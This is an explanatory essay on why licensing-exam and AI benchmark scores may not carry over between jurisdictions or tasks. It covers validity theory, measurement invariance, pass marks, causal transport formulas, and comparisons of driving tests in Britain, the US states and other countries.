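# Licensing exams, AI benchmarks and why results do not carry over between jurisdictions

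## What a licensing exam or benchmark score claims

A licensing exam is a test that a public authority or a profession requires before someone may do an activity such as driving, nursing or practising law. Each jurisdiction (a territory with its own rules and licensing authority, such as a country, state or province) generally decides the content of its own exam. People still use the results elsewhere, such as when drivers move abroad or nurses look for work in another province. AI researchers also give bar exams to language models, which are AI systems that read and write text, and report the results. The exam then serves as a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. The value of a result in a new setting depends first on what it meant in the original one.

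Two people can both hold car licences after passing different tests. One may have passed in Great Britain, where learners sit a hazard perception test. According to the UK government's page *Hazard perception test*, candidates watch 14 video clips of everyday road scenes and click a mouse when something starts to happen that would make a driver change speed or direction. A parked car does not count until its indicator flashes and it begins to move away. The other person may have passed in a place where the test consists of questions on traffic rules and a drive with an examiner, with no video test.

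Both may now drive alone, and a licensing office in a third country sees two similar-looking cards. The British card is evidence that its holder once spotted hazards on film quickly enough. The other driver may be excellent at spotting hazards too, but was tested only on those that happened to come up during the drive, so that card is little evidence either way.

### How designers make a score

Test designers begin with a construct, the ability or quality they want to measure. For a driving test, this is something like safe driving, which authorities may define differently. One may take it to mean knowing the rules and controlling the car. Another may add noticing hazards early, and a third may include knowing when not to drive.

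The test plan comes next. It lists what the test covers and how much each part counts. *Assessment for Licensing and Certification* (Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl, 2025) describes how professions usually develop this plan through a job analysis. Experts list the tasks of the job, a sample of practitioners rates each task for importance or frequency, and the designers then decide which tasks an exam can cover. The book advises repeating the analysis about every seven to ten years, because jobs change. The choice of rating scale can change what the plan includes. Most drivers rarely meet ice, so a survey of frequency might drop it where a survey of importance would keep it. The same survey would produce different plans in Norway and Malta.

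The designers then choose items, the individual questions or tasks. They pick fourteen clips to represent everything that can happen on a road. Some written questions are local items, meaning the correct answer depends on the rules or facts of one place. A question about a town's speed limit is a local item, but a question about how rain affects braking distance is not.

What a score means also depends on the time allowed, the number of attempts and the aids permitted. British candidates get one attempt at each clip. Margolis and colleagues report a randomised experiment on timed case questions for physicians, in which access to an electronic reference did not change what the exam measured. The experimenters thought it might have done so without a time limit, in which case the exam would have measured skill at looking things up and someone with no medical training could have passed.

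The designers then set a scoring rule. In the British test, each developing hazard is worth up to five points, and prompt clicks earn the most. Wrong clicks lose no points, but clicking continuously or in a pattern scores zero. One clip contains two hazards, which brings the total to fifteen and the maximum score to 75. The pass mark, the lowest score that passes, is 44. A candidate who earns full points on eight hazards and four on a ninth passes despite missing the other six, while one who notices all fifteen but reacts so late that each earns two points gets 30 and fails. An authority that worried more about missed hazards than about slow reactions could score the same clicks differently and reverse both results.

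How to combine the parts is also a choice. British learners also answer 50 multiple-choice questions, and *Pass mark and test result*, another UK government page, gives the pass mark for that part as 43. They must pass both parts in the same sitting. A candidate who scored 50 on the questions and 37 on the clips would pass if the authority added the points and required 87 out of 125, but fails under the actual rule.

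The pass mark is a matter of judgement. Panels of experts usually describe the minimum acceptable competence and then estimate which score corresponds to it. With a higher mark, fewer unfit candidates pass but more fit ones fail, and authorities can reasonably differ over which mistake is worse. Even a single authority may set different marks for different groups. The UK government's announcement *Hazard perception clips get a modern makeover* lists pass marks of 44 out of 75 for car drivers and motorcyclists, 57 out of 75 for trainee driving instructors, and 67 out of 100 on a longer test for lorry and bus drivers.

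Separate authorities can also make the same choices. Northern Ireland has its own driver agency, and nidirect's *Taking the theory test* gives the same two pass marks for car drivers there, 43 out of 50 and 44 out of 75.

### Validity belongs to a use

Validity is how well evidence supports the way people use a score. Older textbooks divided it into kinds, which Cook and Hatala (2016) describe for medical teachers in *Validation of educational assessments*. Content validity is whether the items are a relevant and representative sample of the tasks in question. Criterion validity is how well the score agrees with a more definitive standard. It includes predictive validity, which is how well the score forecasts later performance, such as crashes or patient outcomes. Construct validity is whether scores vary as they should if the test measures the intended ability. For example, experienced drivers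 should outscore novices.

Measurement specialists now treat these as kinds of evidence for a single judgement. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychologist Messick argued that validity is a property of what scores mean, not of the test itself, because scores depend on the respondents and the context as well as the items. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* similarly define validity by how well theory and evidence back up a particular reading of the scores for a particular purpose (cited in Shepard, *Evaluating test validity*, 2016). Three American associations of educational researchers, psychologists and measurement specialists, including the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), have published this guide jointly since 1966 (NCME, *Testing Standards*). Calling a driving test "valid" is therefore incomplete without saying what the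 result is for.

Cook and Hatala use the blood test for prostate-specific antigen to show that a test can suit one use and not another. The test is reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer. Doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening healthy men, because levels often rise without cancer, and the result leads to needless biopsies and to treatment that often does no good. The same test remains useful for monitoring men already diagnosed and treated. This also applies to exams. *Advancing the assessment of clinical reasoning across the health professions* gives the example of an exam that shows whether medical students are competent enough to pass a paediatrics placement. The evidence for that use would not justify using the exam to license paediatric residents.

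Messick describes two ways a score can go wrong. A test can leave out part of the construct, as a driving test that doesn't cover hazards arguably does. It can also measure something extra, as when long-winded questions on road rules penalise safe drivers who read slowly. He holds that every test has both faults to some degree. Moving a test to another jurisdiction can make either fault worse, since a newcomer may lose points because the street scenes are unfamiliar, and a local may gain points by knowing them too well.

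Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that the merged definition combines two incompatible concerns, whether a score means what its designers intend and whether a particular use of it is justified. The distinction is fair, since a British hazard score might mean exactly the same thing in another country that still had good reasons not to require it. But an authority deciding on a foreign licence has to answer both questions, whichever one is called "validity".

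### From performance to decision

The measurement theorist Michael Kane turned this idea into a procedure that breaks the use of a score into a chain of four inferences, each of which might fail. In the table below, the chain runs from a candidate's clicks to a licence. The last two columns show where a change of place and a change of task affect the chain.

| Inference | In the British hazard test | If the place changes | If the task changes |
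|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring: from performance to score | The points reflect how well the candidate responded to each clip | The scoring may reward a response that is wrong under the new place's rules | No effect |
| Generalisation: from the score to all similar items | Fourteen other clips would have given about the same result | The range of similar items is different, with other junctions, signs and vehicles | No effect |
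| Extrapolation: from the test to the real task | People who spot hazards on film also spot them at the wheel | Local traffic may call for other habits | A lorry driver needs skills that a car driver does not |
| Decision: from expected performance to an action | People with 44 points or more are fit to go on to the driving test | The new authority may tolerate more risk, or less | A learner's pass mark may be too low for an instructor |

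A change of place can undermine any step in the inference from a score to a prediction, but a change of task does not affect the first two steps. A hazard perception score still measures how well someone spots hazards on film, but it may not predict how safely they will drive a lorry.

The last two links have the least evidence behind them, even in the test's own jurisdiction. Margolis and colleagues observe that testing organisations can usually support scoring and generalisation well, through careful procedures and longer tests. Extrapolation is much harder to support, partly because people who fail a licensing exam never get a licence, so nobody can see how they would have performed. Strength in one link does not make up for weakness in another, so a test can produce consistent scores and still fail to predict performance on the road.

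### A minimum for public protection

According to Margolis and colleagues, an authority requires a licence because incompetent practice could harm the public and customers cannot easily judge competence. The exam separates people who meet a minimum standard from people who do not, so its designers care most about precision around the pass mark. They do not design the scores to predict success in a job or to distinguish between applicants who pass. A delivery firm may require its drivers to hold a licence, for example, but it would be foolish to hire the applicants who scored highest on the hazard perception test for that reason alone.

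However, meeting the minimum standard earns a broad permission. A new driver may legally drive in the country's worst traffic immediately, and a state medical licence does not list procedures to avoid. The pass mark has to be adequate for everything the licence permits locally, which is a reason to compare what two jurisdictions' licences permit as well as their exams.

An exam put to a second use needs new evidence, and courts have sometimes required it. Margolis and colleagues recount *Gulino v. Board of Education*, a New York case that African American and Hispanic teaching candidates brought in 1996 over a certification test. Teachers already working on temporary licences had to pass the test to keep their posts, so the court treated it as an employment test. That meant the content had to match the job, and the court found the evidence for this inadequate. The judge doubted that science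 teachers needed to know about the fine arts. A later version of the test, which concentrated on reading and writing, held up in court.

Researchers also use licensing exams to test language models. They cannot measure "medical knowledge" or "legal reasoning" in a model directly, so they need a stand-in. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a task and a metric that together represent the phenomenon of interest. A licensing exam is convenient because it already has questions by experts, an answer key, a pass mark and human results for comparison. Of the 445 benchmarks in the paper's review, 38.2% reuse earlier benchmarks or human exams. But human candidates usually need a degree and supervised experience as well as the exam, while a model meets only the exam requirement. Researchers also use the scores to rank models, although the designers of licensing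 exams do not set out to rank candidates.

### The case for general skill

One argument against this caution is that much skill is general. Wet tarmac lengthens braking distances in both Leeds and Lyon, kidneys work the same way in every province, and drivers who look well ahead keep the habit abroad. The general skills take years to learn, while local rules may take an evening. On this view, a score earned in one country should be some evidence of skill in any other, and a candidate who comes top in one will seldom come bottom in the next. Rejecting every transfer would also undermine licences at home, which rely on results carrying over from a handful of clips to a whole road network, and from a test at seventeen to driving at sixty.

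Cook and Hatala hold that, strictly speaking, evidence applies only to the purpose, context and group for which researchers collected it. They add that people routinely draw on older evidence, and that consistent findings across varied settings are a good reason to do so. Messick calls it "a persistent and perennial empirical question" whether a score's meaning holds across groups and settings. Both positions allow that a result may carry over almost intact.

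General skill is a good reason to carry over the claim that one candidate is better than another. It is a weaker reason to carry over the claim that a candidate is good enough, because that also depends on the pass mark. Two countries could rank the same ten drivers identically, but one could license eight of them and the other three.

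## When a score should carry over, in theory

A score from place A supports a conclusion in place B when five conditions hold. Researchers can check each of them, at least in principle.

| Condition | Check | How it could fail for a driver |
|---|---|---|
| The same construct: both places mean the same ability | Compare the test plans, and see whether scores go together with other measures of that ability | B counts care around cyclists as part of safe driving, and A does not |
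| Measurement invariance: people of equal ability get the same expected score | Fit one statistical model to answers from both places and see whether its parameters agree | The translated questions are harder to read in B |
| The same relation between score and task | Compare how scores forecast crashes in each place | Knowing who has priority prevents fewer crashes where other drivers ignore it |
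| A similar mix of candidates | Compare the ability and experience of applicants | Many of B's applicants have never had a lesson |
| A pass mark tied to the same level of risk | Estimate the crash risk of people who score exactly at each mark | B tolerates fewer crashes than A |

The last condition matters for passing and failing, but not for ranking candidates.

### The same construct

A high score on fourteen clips of British roads may mean that a candidate is good at spotting hazards in general, or only in British traffic. Both explanations fit the same clicks. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, takes this problem from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who showed that the same observations can fit rules that predict different things about the next case. Similarly, an AI model that scores high on legal questions may be good at legal reasoning in general, or only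 at answering questions about a text that the examiner supplies. These explanations predict different results once the model has to find the current law by itself, but more questions of the original kind would not distinguish them.

The usual statistical check is to see which scores correlate. Kearns (2025) describes it for benchmarks in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. A model that does well on one mathematics benchmark should do well on another, and scores on the two should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on a history quiz. Language models often do poorly on the second part. Kearns cites an analysis of 591 models in which scores on different benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.73 and a single general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation. That factor may partly reflect model size. The models are also an odd population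 to generalise from, because companies may release only those that test well, and new models keep replacing old ones.

Two places can also agree on what safe driving consists of but weigh the parts differently. Suppose exam A gives 80% of its marks to local rules and 20% to hazards. Candidate P scores 95 on rules and 50 on hazards, for a total of 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 50 = 86. Candidate Q scores 80 on rules and 90 on hazards, for a total of 82, so P ranks higher.

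Driving in B depends 30% on rules and 70% on hazards, and the rules are different. On B's rules P scores 60 and Q scores 55, while their hazard scores stay the same. P's total falls to 53 and Q's to 79.5.

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| A's weights, A's rules | 86 | 82 |
| A's weights, B's rules | 58 | 62 |
| B's weights, A's rules | 63.5 | 87 |
| B's weights, B's rules | 53 | 79.5 |

Either change alone would have reversed the order. P's strength is local knowledge, which loses value when the rules change or count for less. Even on A's own rules, P stays ahead only if rules make up more than about 73% of the total.

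A reversal requires candidates with different strengths. If Q had beaten P on both parts in both places, no choice of weights could have put P first. Reversals are also rarer when the two skills are more closely correlated among candidates, as the argument from general skill assumes. To find out whether a reversal would occur, B needs the scores on each part, which the total of 86 doesn't show. Reynolds likewise argues that whoever reports a benchmark result has to keep the detail that a later use will need.

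### Equal ability, equal score

Psychologists use the latent factor model to separate scores from the abilities behind them. "Latent" means that nobody can observe the ability directly. Kearns gives the simplest version:

$$x = Lf + e$$

Here $x$ is the list of one person's scores on the items, and $f$ is the shorter list of that person's hidden abilities. $L$ is a table of loadings, which measure how strongly the score on each item depends on each ability. The errors, $e$, include the effects of tiredness, luck and confusing wording.

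This version has no term for how hard an item is. To compare countries, researchers add an intercept $\tau$ for each item, the expected score of a person whose ability is at the zero point of the scale:

$$x = \tau + Lf + e$$

Measurement invariance requires the loadings $L$ and the intercepts $\tau$ to be the same in both places. If a test measures one ability, *f*, and drivers in A score 50 + 8*f* on average, then a driver in A with *f* = 1 has an expected score of 58.

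If the intercept in B is 44, every driver there scores six points less than an equally able driver in A. With a pass mark of 55, the driver with *f* = 1 would expect to pass in A but to score 52 and fail in B. Hazard tests could have this fault if drivers used to heavy traffic wait longer before they click.

Unequal loadings have a different effect, because the distortion depends on the driver's ability. If B's intercept is 50 but its loading is 4, a strong driver with *f* = 2 has an expected score of 58 there instead of 66, and a weak one with *f* = −2 has an expected score of 42 instead of 34. Strong drivers therefore score too low and weak ones too high. Equal chances of passing also require the errors to vary by the same amount in both places. *Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited* (Heesen and Romeijn, 2022) includes this condition in its definition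 of invariance.

Researchers usually test for invariance in steps, forcing more of the model to be equal each time and looking at how much worse it fits:

- Configural invariance means that the same items belong to the same abilities everywhere. An item can fail this if people read it in different ways. *Assessing measurement invariance of familism and parental respect across race/ethnicity in adolescents* gives the example of "fussy", which means picky in British English and easily upset in American English.
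- Metric invariance adds equal loadings. Researchers can then compare how the ability relates to other things in each country.
- Scalar invariance adds equal intercepts. Comparing national averages requires this, and so does applying one pass mark to everybody.

Scalar invariance often fails for long questionnaires on mixed subjects. *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026) describes the common remedy, partial invariance, in which researchers let the items that violate invariance differ between groups and hold a set of anchor items equal to define the common scale. This works only if the anchors really are equal, which researchers cannot fully check by fitting the model. If translation made every item harder in proportion to its loading, the model would fit perfectly and drivers in B would appear to have less ability.

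It is also unclear how much a failed step matters for pass/fail decisions. Lai and Zhang (2021) found surprisingly little research on how non-invariance affects their accuracy.

### Driving questionnaires in several countries

*Measurement invariance of the driving inattention scale (ARDES) across 7 countries* (Castro, Doncel and colleagues, 2024) applies these checks to a questionnaire about lapses of attention. Drivers rate how often they make certain mistakes, from "never or almost never" to "always or almost always". The 18 items in the analysis cover errors of navigation, manoeuvring and control, such as missing a turn, overlooking a pedestrian or choosing the wrong gear. The sample was 2,395 drivers from Argentina, Australia, Brazil, China, Spain, the UK and the US.

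The same grouping of items and the same loadings fit the data from all seven countries. On a common index of fit, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.90, the model scored 0.946 when only the grouping had to be equal and 0.951 when the loadings did too. The score fell to 0.860 when the intercepts also had to be equal, so full scalar invariance failed.

Castro and colleagues then used alignment, a method that allows small differences and flags large ones. It flagged 12.3% of the intercepts and 0.8% of the loadings, or 8.6% overall. This is well under the 25% that the method's developers treat as the limit for trustworthy comparisons.

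Five items worked the same way in every country. One was about briefly forgetting one's destination, and another about trying to pull away when the car isn't in first gear. Such slips have little to do with local law. The only loading that differed between countries was for an item about not noticing traffic lights, which was a weaker sign of inattention in China. Castro and colleagues suggest this may be because China began treating yellow lights much like red ones in 2013, though they did not test the explanation.

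They conclude that the scale is "cultural-free", which is too strong because more than half of the intercepts differed in at least one country. The samples also differed in age and recruitment, not just in nationality. The team recruited its British drivers at an airport near Granada and at the Alhambra, and their average age was 53. The Australians answered online and averaged 30.

Öztürk, Madigan and colleagues (2025), in *Using a traffic climate scale to understand drivers' perceptions of their traffic*, surveyed 7,896 licensed drivers from online panels in eight countries. These samples were better matched, with similar proportions of each age group and sex. The drivers rated 16 descriptions of their local traffic, such as "chaotic" and "free-flowing". Again, equal loadings held across countries but full equality of intercepts did not. Partial invariance held once the researchers let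 the intercepts of eight items differ, including "depends on luck" and "irritating". Greek drivers rated their traffic as the most emotionally demanding, but the researchers held intercepts equal for only four of the eight items that measure this, and they advise caution when comparing countries' averages.

A questionnaire can also become more comparable across countries by losing content. Useche, Scott-Parker and colleagues (2026), in *A cross-cultural perspective on risky young drivers' behavior*, gave 44 questions about risky driving to 3,989 young drivers in 12 countries. They dropped the two questions about driving after drinking or taking drugs because the answers fitted the model poorly. They suspect that stigma and differing laws made those answers less reliable. The remaining 42 questions had equal loadings in richer and poorer countries but narrowly failed the test for equal intercepts.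 The shorter questionnaire no longer covers two of the best-known dangers of young people's driving.

All three questionnaires passed the test for equal loadings but failed the test for fully equal intercepts. If driving exams behave similarly, a foreign score would be good evidence of how candidates from the same country compare, but weaker evidence of whether they would reach another country's pass mark. The parallel is loose, though, because exams have right answers, while these questionnaires ask people to describe themselves and their roads.

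### The same relation between score and task

A licensing exam can measure the same ability equally well in two countries, yet its scores may predict crashes in only one. The standard check, which comes from the psychologist Anne Cleary, is to fit a line predicting later performance from scores in each group and see whether the lines coincide. For licensing exams, researchers have to do this without data on the later performance of people who failed.

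*Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance* (Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts, 2008) discusses a proof by the psychometrician Roger Millsap that an invariant test will almost never predict performance equally in two groups that differ in average ability.

Even when a driving test treats all candidates identically, the same score can predict slightly worse driving in one jurisdiction than in another. Every score contains some luck, so the best estimate of a person's ability lies between their score and their group's average. Suppose the average is 70 in jurisdiction A and 60 in jurisdiction B, and 80% of the variation in scores reflects real differences in ability. For a candidate who scores 80, the best estimate is 70 + 0.8 × 10 = 78 in A and 60 + 0.8 × 20 = 76 in B. The gap is smaller when the test is more reliable.

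Whether the prediction lines match therefore does not prove that a test is fair or unfair. Borsboom and colleagues would define bias as a lack of measurement invariance, partly because a designer could make the predictions match by adding items that are biased against the lower-scoring group. That is a good argument about bias, but a licensing authority still needs the predictions because its purpose is to limit harm on the road.

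### The mix of candidates

Suppose a driving test passes 90% of safe applicants and 30% of unsafe ones. In jurisdiction A, 10% of applicants are unsafe. Out of 1,000 applicants, the test passes 810 of the 900 safe ones and 30 of the 100 unsafe ones, so 3.6% of those who pass are unsafe. In jurisdiction B, 40% of applicants are unsafe. Out of 1,000 applicants, the same test passes 540 of the 600 safe ones and 120 of the 400 unsafe ones, so 18% of those who pass are unsafe.

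The test has not changed, but a driver who passes in B is about five times as likely to be unsafe as one who passes in A. A fail, though, is a more reliable sign of an unsafe driver in B, where about 82% of the people who fail are unsafe, compared with 44% in A.

For simplicity, the example keeps the 90% and 30% fixed. Borsboom and colleagues showed that these rates generally shift too when ability is a matter of degree, even if the test is perfectly invariant. Heesen and Romeijn corrected a mistake in the part of that work on groups with unequal spreads of ability, and proved the central result under weaker assumptions.

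The rates shift because "unsafe" covers both people just below the standard and people far below it. In a country with weaker applicants, more of the unsafe ones are far below the standard and are likely to fail, and more of the safe ones are borderline and fail by bad luck. If only 25% of unsafe applicants and 85% of safe ones pass in B for this reason, the unsafe share of those who pass is 16.4% instead of 18%, which is still far above A's figure. Heesen and Romeijn prove that if the groups differ only in their average, a pass is less trustworthy in the weaker group.

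An authority can check this condition by trying the test on a sample of its own applicants and comparing the results with an independent measure of who is safe. The pass rate alone is a rough warning sign. In the simple example, it drops from 84% in A to 66% in B.

### A pass mark tied to the same risk

A pass mark copied from another jurisdiction may represent a different level of ability if the items are easier or the intercepts differ. Researchers can use shared anchor items to put both exams on one scale, then estimate the crash risk of people who score exactly at each pass mark.

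B's authority might instead want unsafe drivers to make up the same 3.6% of those who pass. If 90% of safe applicants still passed, the test could pass no more than 5% of unsafe ones, down from 30%. Raising the pass mark alone would not work, because it would also fail more safe applicants. B would need a more accurate test, or better training before it.

An authority could also set a stricter pass mark only for groups with a larger share of unsafe applicants. Borsboom and colleagues point out that many people consider this unfair and that it may be illegal, since equally able candidates would face different pass marks. The authority may therefore have to choose between holding equally able candidates to the same standard and keeping the risk equal across groups.

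If the two authorities accept different risks, their pass marks should differ. A foreign score is then more useful than a foreign pass, because the new authority can apply its own pass mark to it.

### Reweighting a result for the new place

Sometimes researchers can correct for a difference between places. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, imagine a randomised trial in Los Angeles that measures the effect of a treatment in each age group. New Yorkers are older on average, so the overall result from Los Angeles would be wrong for them. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, the following transport formula gives the result for New York:

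$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z)$$

The left side is the probability of outcome $y$ in New York if everyone there received treatment $x$. The notation $do(x)$ means that someone sets $x$ deliberately, as in an experiment. On the right, $P(y \mid do(x), z)$ is the Los Angeles result for age group $z$, and $P^*(z)$ is the share of New Yorkers in that group. The formula multiplies the two for each group and adds the products.

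The same calculation works for a driving course. Suppose a trial in A finds that a hazard course prevents 10 crashes a year per 1,000 new drivers in towns and 2 per 1,000 in the countryside. If 80% of A's new drivers live in towns, the course prevents 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 crashes per 1,000 overall. If only 25% of B's do, it would prevent 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4 per 1,000 there. Using A's overall figure for B would therefore overstate the benefit by a factor of more than two.

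Pearl and Bareinboim add that the approach can help with purely statistical findings, which would include forecasts from exam scores. The weights are then the mix of conditions among people in B who have that score.

Reweighting goes wrong in several situations:

- **The recorded variable is a proxy.** Suppose the researchers recorded language skill instead of age, and the two cities differ in it. If New Yorkers are older, the result needs adjusting. If they are the same age and simply learn the language earlier, it carries over unchanged. The data can look identical in both cases, so the researchers have to know the cause. Years since getting a licence have the same problem as a stand-in for driving experience, since people in a city with good trains may hardly drive.
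- **The treatment changes the variable.** If a hazard course makes people avoid driving at night, B's present share of night driving is the wrong weight. The formula needs the share after people in B have taken the course.
- **No set of measured conditions accounts for the difference.** Perhaps other road users in B react differently to a mistake, and nobody has measured how. The effect for each group then differs between the places, and new weights cannot repair it.
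- **B has conditions that A lacks.** A trial in a country without ice gives no result for icy roads, so there is nothing to reweight.

Bareinboim and Pearl's *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) adds an algorithm that finds a valid formula whenever one exists. The algorithm's input is a diagram of what causes what, marked wherever the two places might differ. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) points out that this theory assumes both places share the same variables and the same diagram, and differ only in known parts of it. A licensing authority will rarely know that much about a foreign road system.

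For AI systems, even the weights needed to adjust a score to a new setting can be unavailable. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) observes that a system's inputs in an open-ended conversation depend on the users, the interface and the system's own earlier replies. A road authority can survey its traffic, but nobody has a comparable survey of future conversations.

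### Joining separate findings

Different teams usually check these conditions in different studies, and it may not be possible to combine their findings. Reynolds argues that good evidence for each step amounts to good evidence for the whole argument only if the steps match in five respects: the object of study, the population, the conditions, the outcome and the period.

Suppose one study finds that scores on a hazard test forecast crashes among learners in A, and another finds that the same test is invariant between bus drivers in A and B. Even if both studies are sound, they don't establish that the test forecasts crashes among learners in B. That would also require evidence that the test is invariant between learners in A and B, and that scores relate to crashes in B as they do in A.

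A local study can also make the chain unnecessary. Reynolds describes a firm that tests an AI tool, together with its human reviewers, on a sample of its own work. The firm can rely on that result without the benchmark score. Similarly, an authority that tests newcomers on its own roads does not need their foreign scores, though it then has to pay for a test that carrying over the scores was supposed to avoid.

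## Driving tests compared on paper

Two authorities can begin to check whether their driving tests measure the same thing by reading each other's rules. The National Academies' *Predicting High-Risk Drivers* (2025) contains such a comparison, which a US research team made while working on a better road test. The team read the regulations and official websites of all 50 states and the District of Columbia as they stood in November 2022, and sorted the contents into ten categories, such as the roads examiners use, the scoring, and the wait after a fail. TRL, a British transport research organisation, led a companion review of 36 of the 38 countries in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries.

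The report therefore describes the tests as they were in 2022, and Britain, for one, has since changed its test. The method also cannot distinguish a state that leaves something out of its test from one that tests it but doesn't say so publicly. Iowa and Wyoming, for example, did not appear to share any information about their road tests online.

### The American states

Of the 51 jurisdictions, 43 had a rule about the type of road. Thirty-eight required open roads, and 32 of those explicitly required traffic on the route. Rhode Island and Virginia required a closed road, where an examiner cannot see how the candidate deals with other traffic. Maryland used both, Michigan usually kept to open roads, and Kansas allowed either. Fourteen states published fixed test hours, usually ending between 3:00 and 5:00 in the afternoon, and three more allowed tests only in daylight, so examiners there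 will rarely see anyone drive in the dark.

The team looked for five kinds of content: knowing the car's controls, sitting and looking properly, manoeuvring, obeying signs and signals, and driving among other road users. California and New York covered all five. Kansas listed manoeuvring and driving among other road users, but nothing on signs. Rhode Island listed only controls and manoeuvring, and South Dakota only manoeuvring.

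Only 24 states made public how they score the road test. Eighteen of these deducted points for errors, and six added points for things done correctly. States also differed on repeated errors. California, Montana, Nebraska, Texas and West Virginia counted an error every time it occurred, while Washington counted it once. A learner who makes the same scored error six times has six errors in California and one in Washington, so the same drive could fail in California and pass in Washington.

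The scoring matched the advertised content, at least in outline, in 11 of the 24 states. Texas was not one of them. The Texas handbook listed proper use of the clutch and turn signals among the skills learners should be ready to show, but the state's scoring method included neither. It did include the approach to a corner, which the handbook left out. A comparison of test plans would therefore describe Texas differently depending on which document it used.

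Twenty-five states published reasons for failing a candidate automatically. Twenty-one listed breaking a traffic law, 19 a crash and 14 reckless driving. Seven listed any error that forces the examiner or another road user to act to prevent a crash, and five listed not wearing a seat belt. Examiners in the remaining states presumably also fail people who crash, so the differences in these counts are probably due more to what states publish than to what they tolerate.

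Some new drivers never had to take the state's road test at all:

- Iowa could waive it for people who completed driver education, unless the driver was under 18 and a parent asked for the test.
- Oregon exempted people who took a specialised course.
- Wyoming let examiners waive it for people who had completed an approved course, but not for anyone who had already failed.
- Illinois waived it for learners under 18 who earned an A or a B in driver education and passed a driving exam during the course.
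- Mississippi could waive it for teenagers who completed driver education, or whose parents confirmed that they had done 50 hours of supervised practice.

The Illinois learner has passed a driving exam given by a school, whereas the Mississippi teenager may have driven only in front of family.

### Other OECD countries

Most of the countries in the companion review tested entirely on public roads. Costa Rica, Estonia, Japan and Slovakia did part of the test off the road. Theory tests were common, but separate hazard perception tests were not. Most scoring seemed to follow the British pattern, in which a candidate can pass with several minor faults but fails for one serious fault.

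A few countries included independent driving, in which candidates find their own way for part of the test. In Britain and the Netherlands, they can follow signs or a satnav. In Chile, they apparently had to reach five or six destinations from memory, which makes that part nearly a test of local knowledge, because an excellent driver who had just arrived would not know where to go.

European Union law narrows some of these differences. *Novice driver preparation* (Genschow, Sturzbecher and Willmes-Lenz, 2014) compared 44 countries, using literature and surveys of ministries, instructors' associations and testing organisations. It describes an EU directive that lists topics for the theory test and requires at least two types of special manoeuvre on the practical test, including one in reverse. Countries still had a lot of freedom. Poland's theory test had 18 questions and Sweden's had 65. Finland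 drew its questions from a pool of 300, and Spain from one of 1,600.

Local roads also affect what a test can include. Austrian test drives were supposed to cover four environments, from traffic-calmed streets to motorways. Most test centres could not fit all four into 25 minutes, so the rules required only three. Two people could therefore pass the same national test even if only one of them drove on a motorway.

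### Five systems, step by step

In Great Britain, a learner who has passed the questions and the hazard clips takes a road test. The government's page *What happens during the test* describes an eyesight check, two questions about vehicle safety, and about 40 minutes of driving in varied traffic, but not on motorways. The candidate also does one of three reversing exercises and follows a satnav or traffic signs for about 20 minutes. Taking a wrong turning does not count as a fault. According to another government page, *Car driving test*, a candidate passes with no more than 15 minor faults and no serious or dangerous ones.

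The testing agency changed this test on 24 November 2025, after a trial at 20 test centres. Its post *making adjustments to the driving test* (2025) announced that each test would have three stops instead of four, and that independent driving could last for the whole drive. Examiners would ask for an emergency stop in one test in seven, down from one in three. An earlier bulletin, *Trialling changes to the driving test*, explained why the agency wanted fewer stops. Examiners have to find slow roads for them, which limits how far they can go and how many fast roads they can reach. A British pass from 2026 is therefore likely to reflect more driving on fast roads than one from 2024, but it is weaker evidence that the driver can stop in an emergency.

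Genschow and his co-authors argue that independent driving makes the test more realistic, since nobody dictates each turn to a driver in daily life. But it also gives the examiner less control over which tasks the candidate faces, so they think it should not make up the entire test.

*DRIVINGVQA* (Corbière, Roburin and colleagues, 2025) describes the French theory exam as 40 multiple-choice questions with a pass mark of 35. A question can have several correct options, and candidates must select all of them to score. In 2014 they had 20 seconds for each question. British candidates have 57 minutes for 50 questions, or about 68 seconds each, and can go back and change any answer, according to the government's page on *multiple choice questions*. Genschow and colleagues point out that a time limit on each question turns a test of knowledge partly into a test of speed. In their survey, the minimum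 time in traffic for the French road test was 25 minutes or less. The test included some independent driving and questions from the examiner about situations on the way.

Japan tests candidates first on a special track with traffic lights and obstacles, and then on the road. The National Academies team took its description of the track from a YouTube video, so the details are less certain than those for Britain. The team suggests that congested roads might explain the need for a safe place to test. A track also lets an examiner set every candidate the same task, which is difficult in live traffic. The track lacks other road users, but the second stage makes up for this. Rhode Island and Virginia had no such stage.

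Norway spreads the assessment over the training. Learners must complete several stages with an instructor, including first aid, night driving, slippery roads, and two long trips with overtaking on a motorway. Once the instructor is satisfied, an examiner from the Norwegian Public Roads Administration conducts the final test. In 2014 the test included a drive of about 60 minutes, with 50 to 80% of the time outside built-up areas. Each test centre had at least six standard routes and replaced at least one of them every year. A computer picked the route just before the test, so candidates could not rehearse it that morning.

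Mississippi is the lenient example. With the waiver, teenagers could get a licence on a parent's word that they had practised for 50 hours. Nobody independent checked how well they drove, although that much practice may be better preparation than a short course.

| System | What a pass attests | What it does not attest |
|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | Knowledge of the rules, prompt responses to filmed hazards, and about 40 minutes of safe driving in traffic | Motorway driving and, in most cases, an emergency stop |
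| France | Knowledge of the rules, under time pressure as of 2014, and a shorter drive in traffic | Prompt responses to filmed hazards, as of 2014 |
| Japan | Car control on a closed track, then driving on the road | Doing the track exercises with other traffic around |
| Norway | Instructor-approved training at night, on slippery roads and on long trips, then a long drive with a state examiner | An examiner's own judgement of driving at night or on ice |
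| Mississippi, with the parental waiver (2022) | A parent's statement that the driver practised for 50 hours | Any examiner's judgement of the driving |

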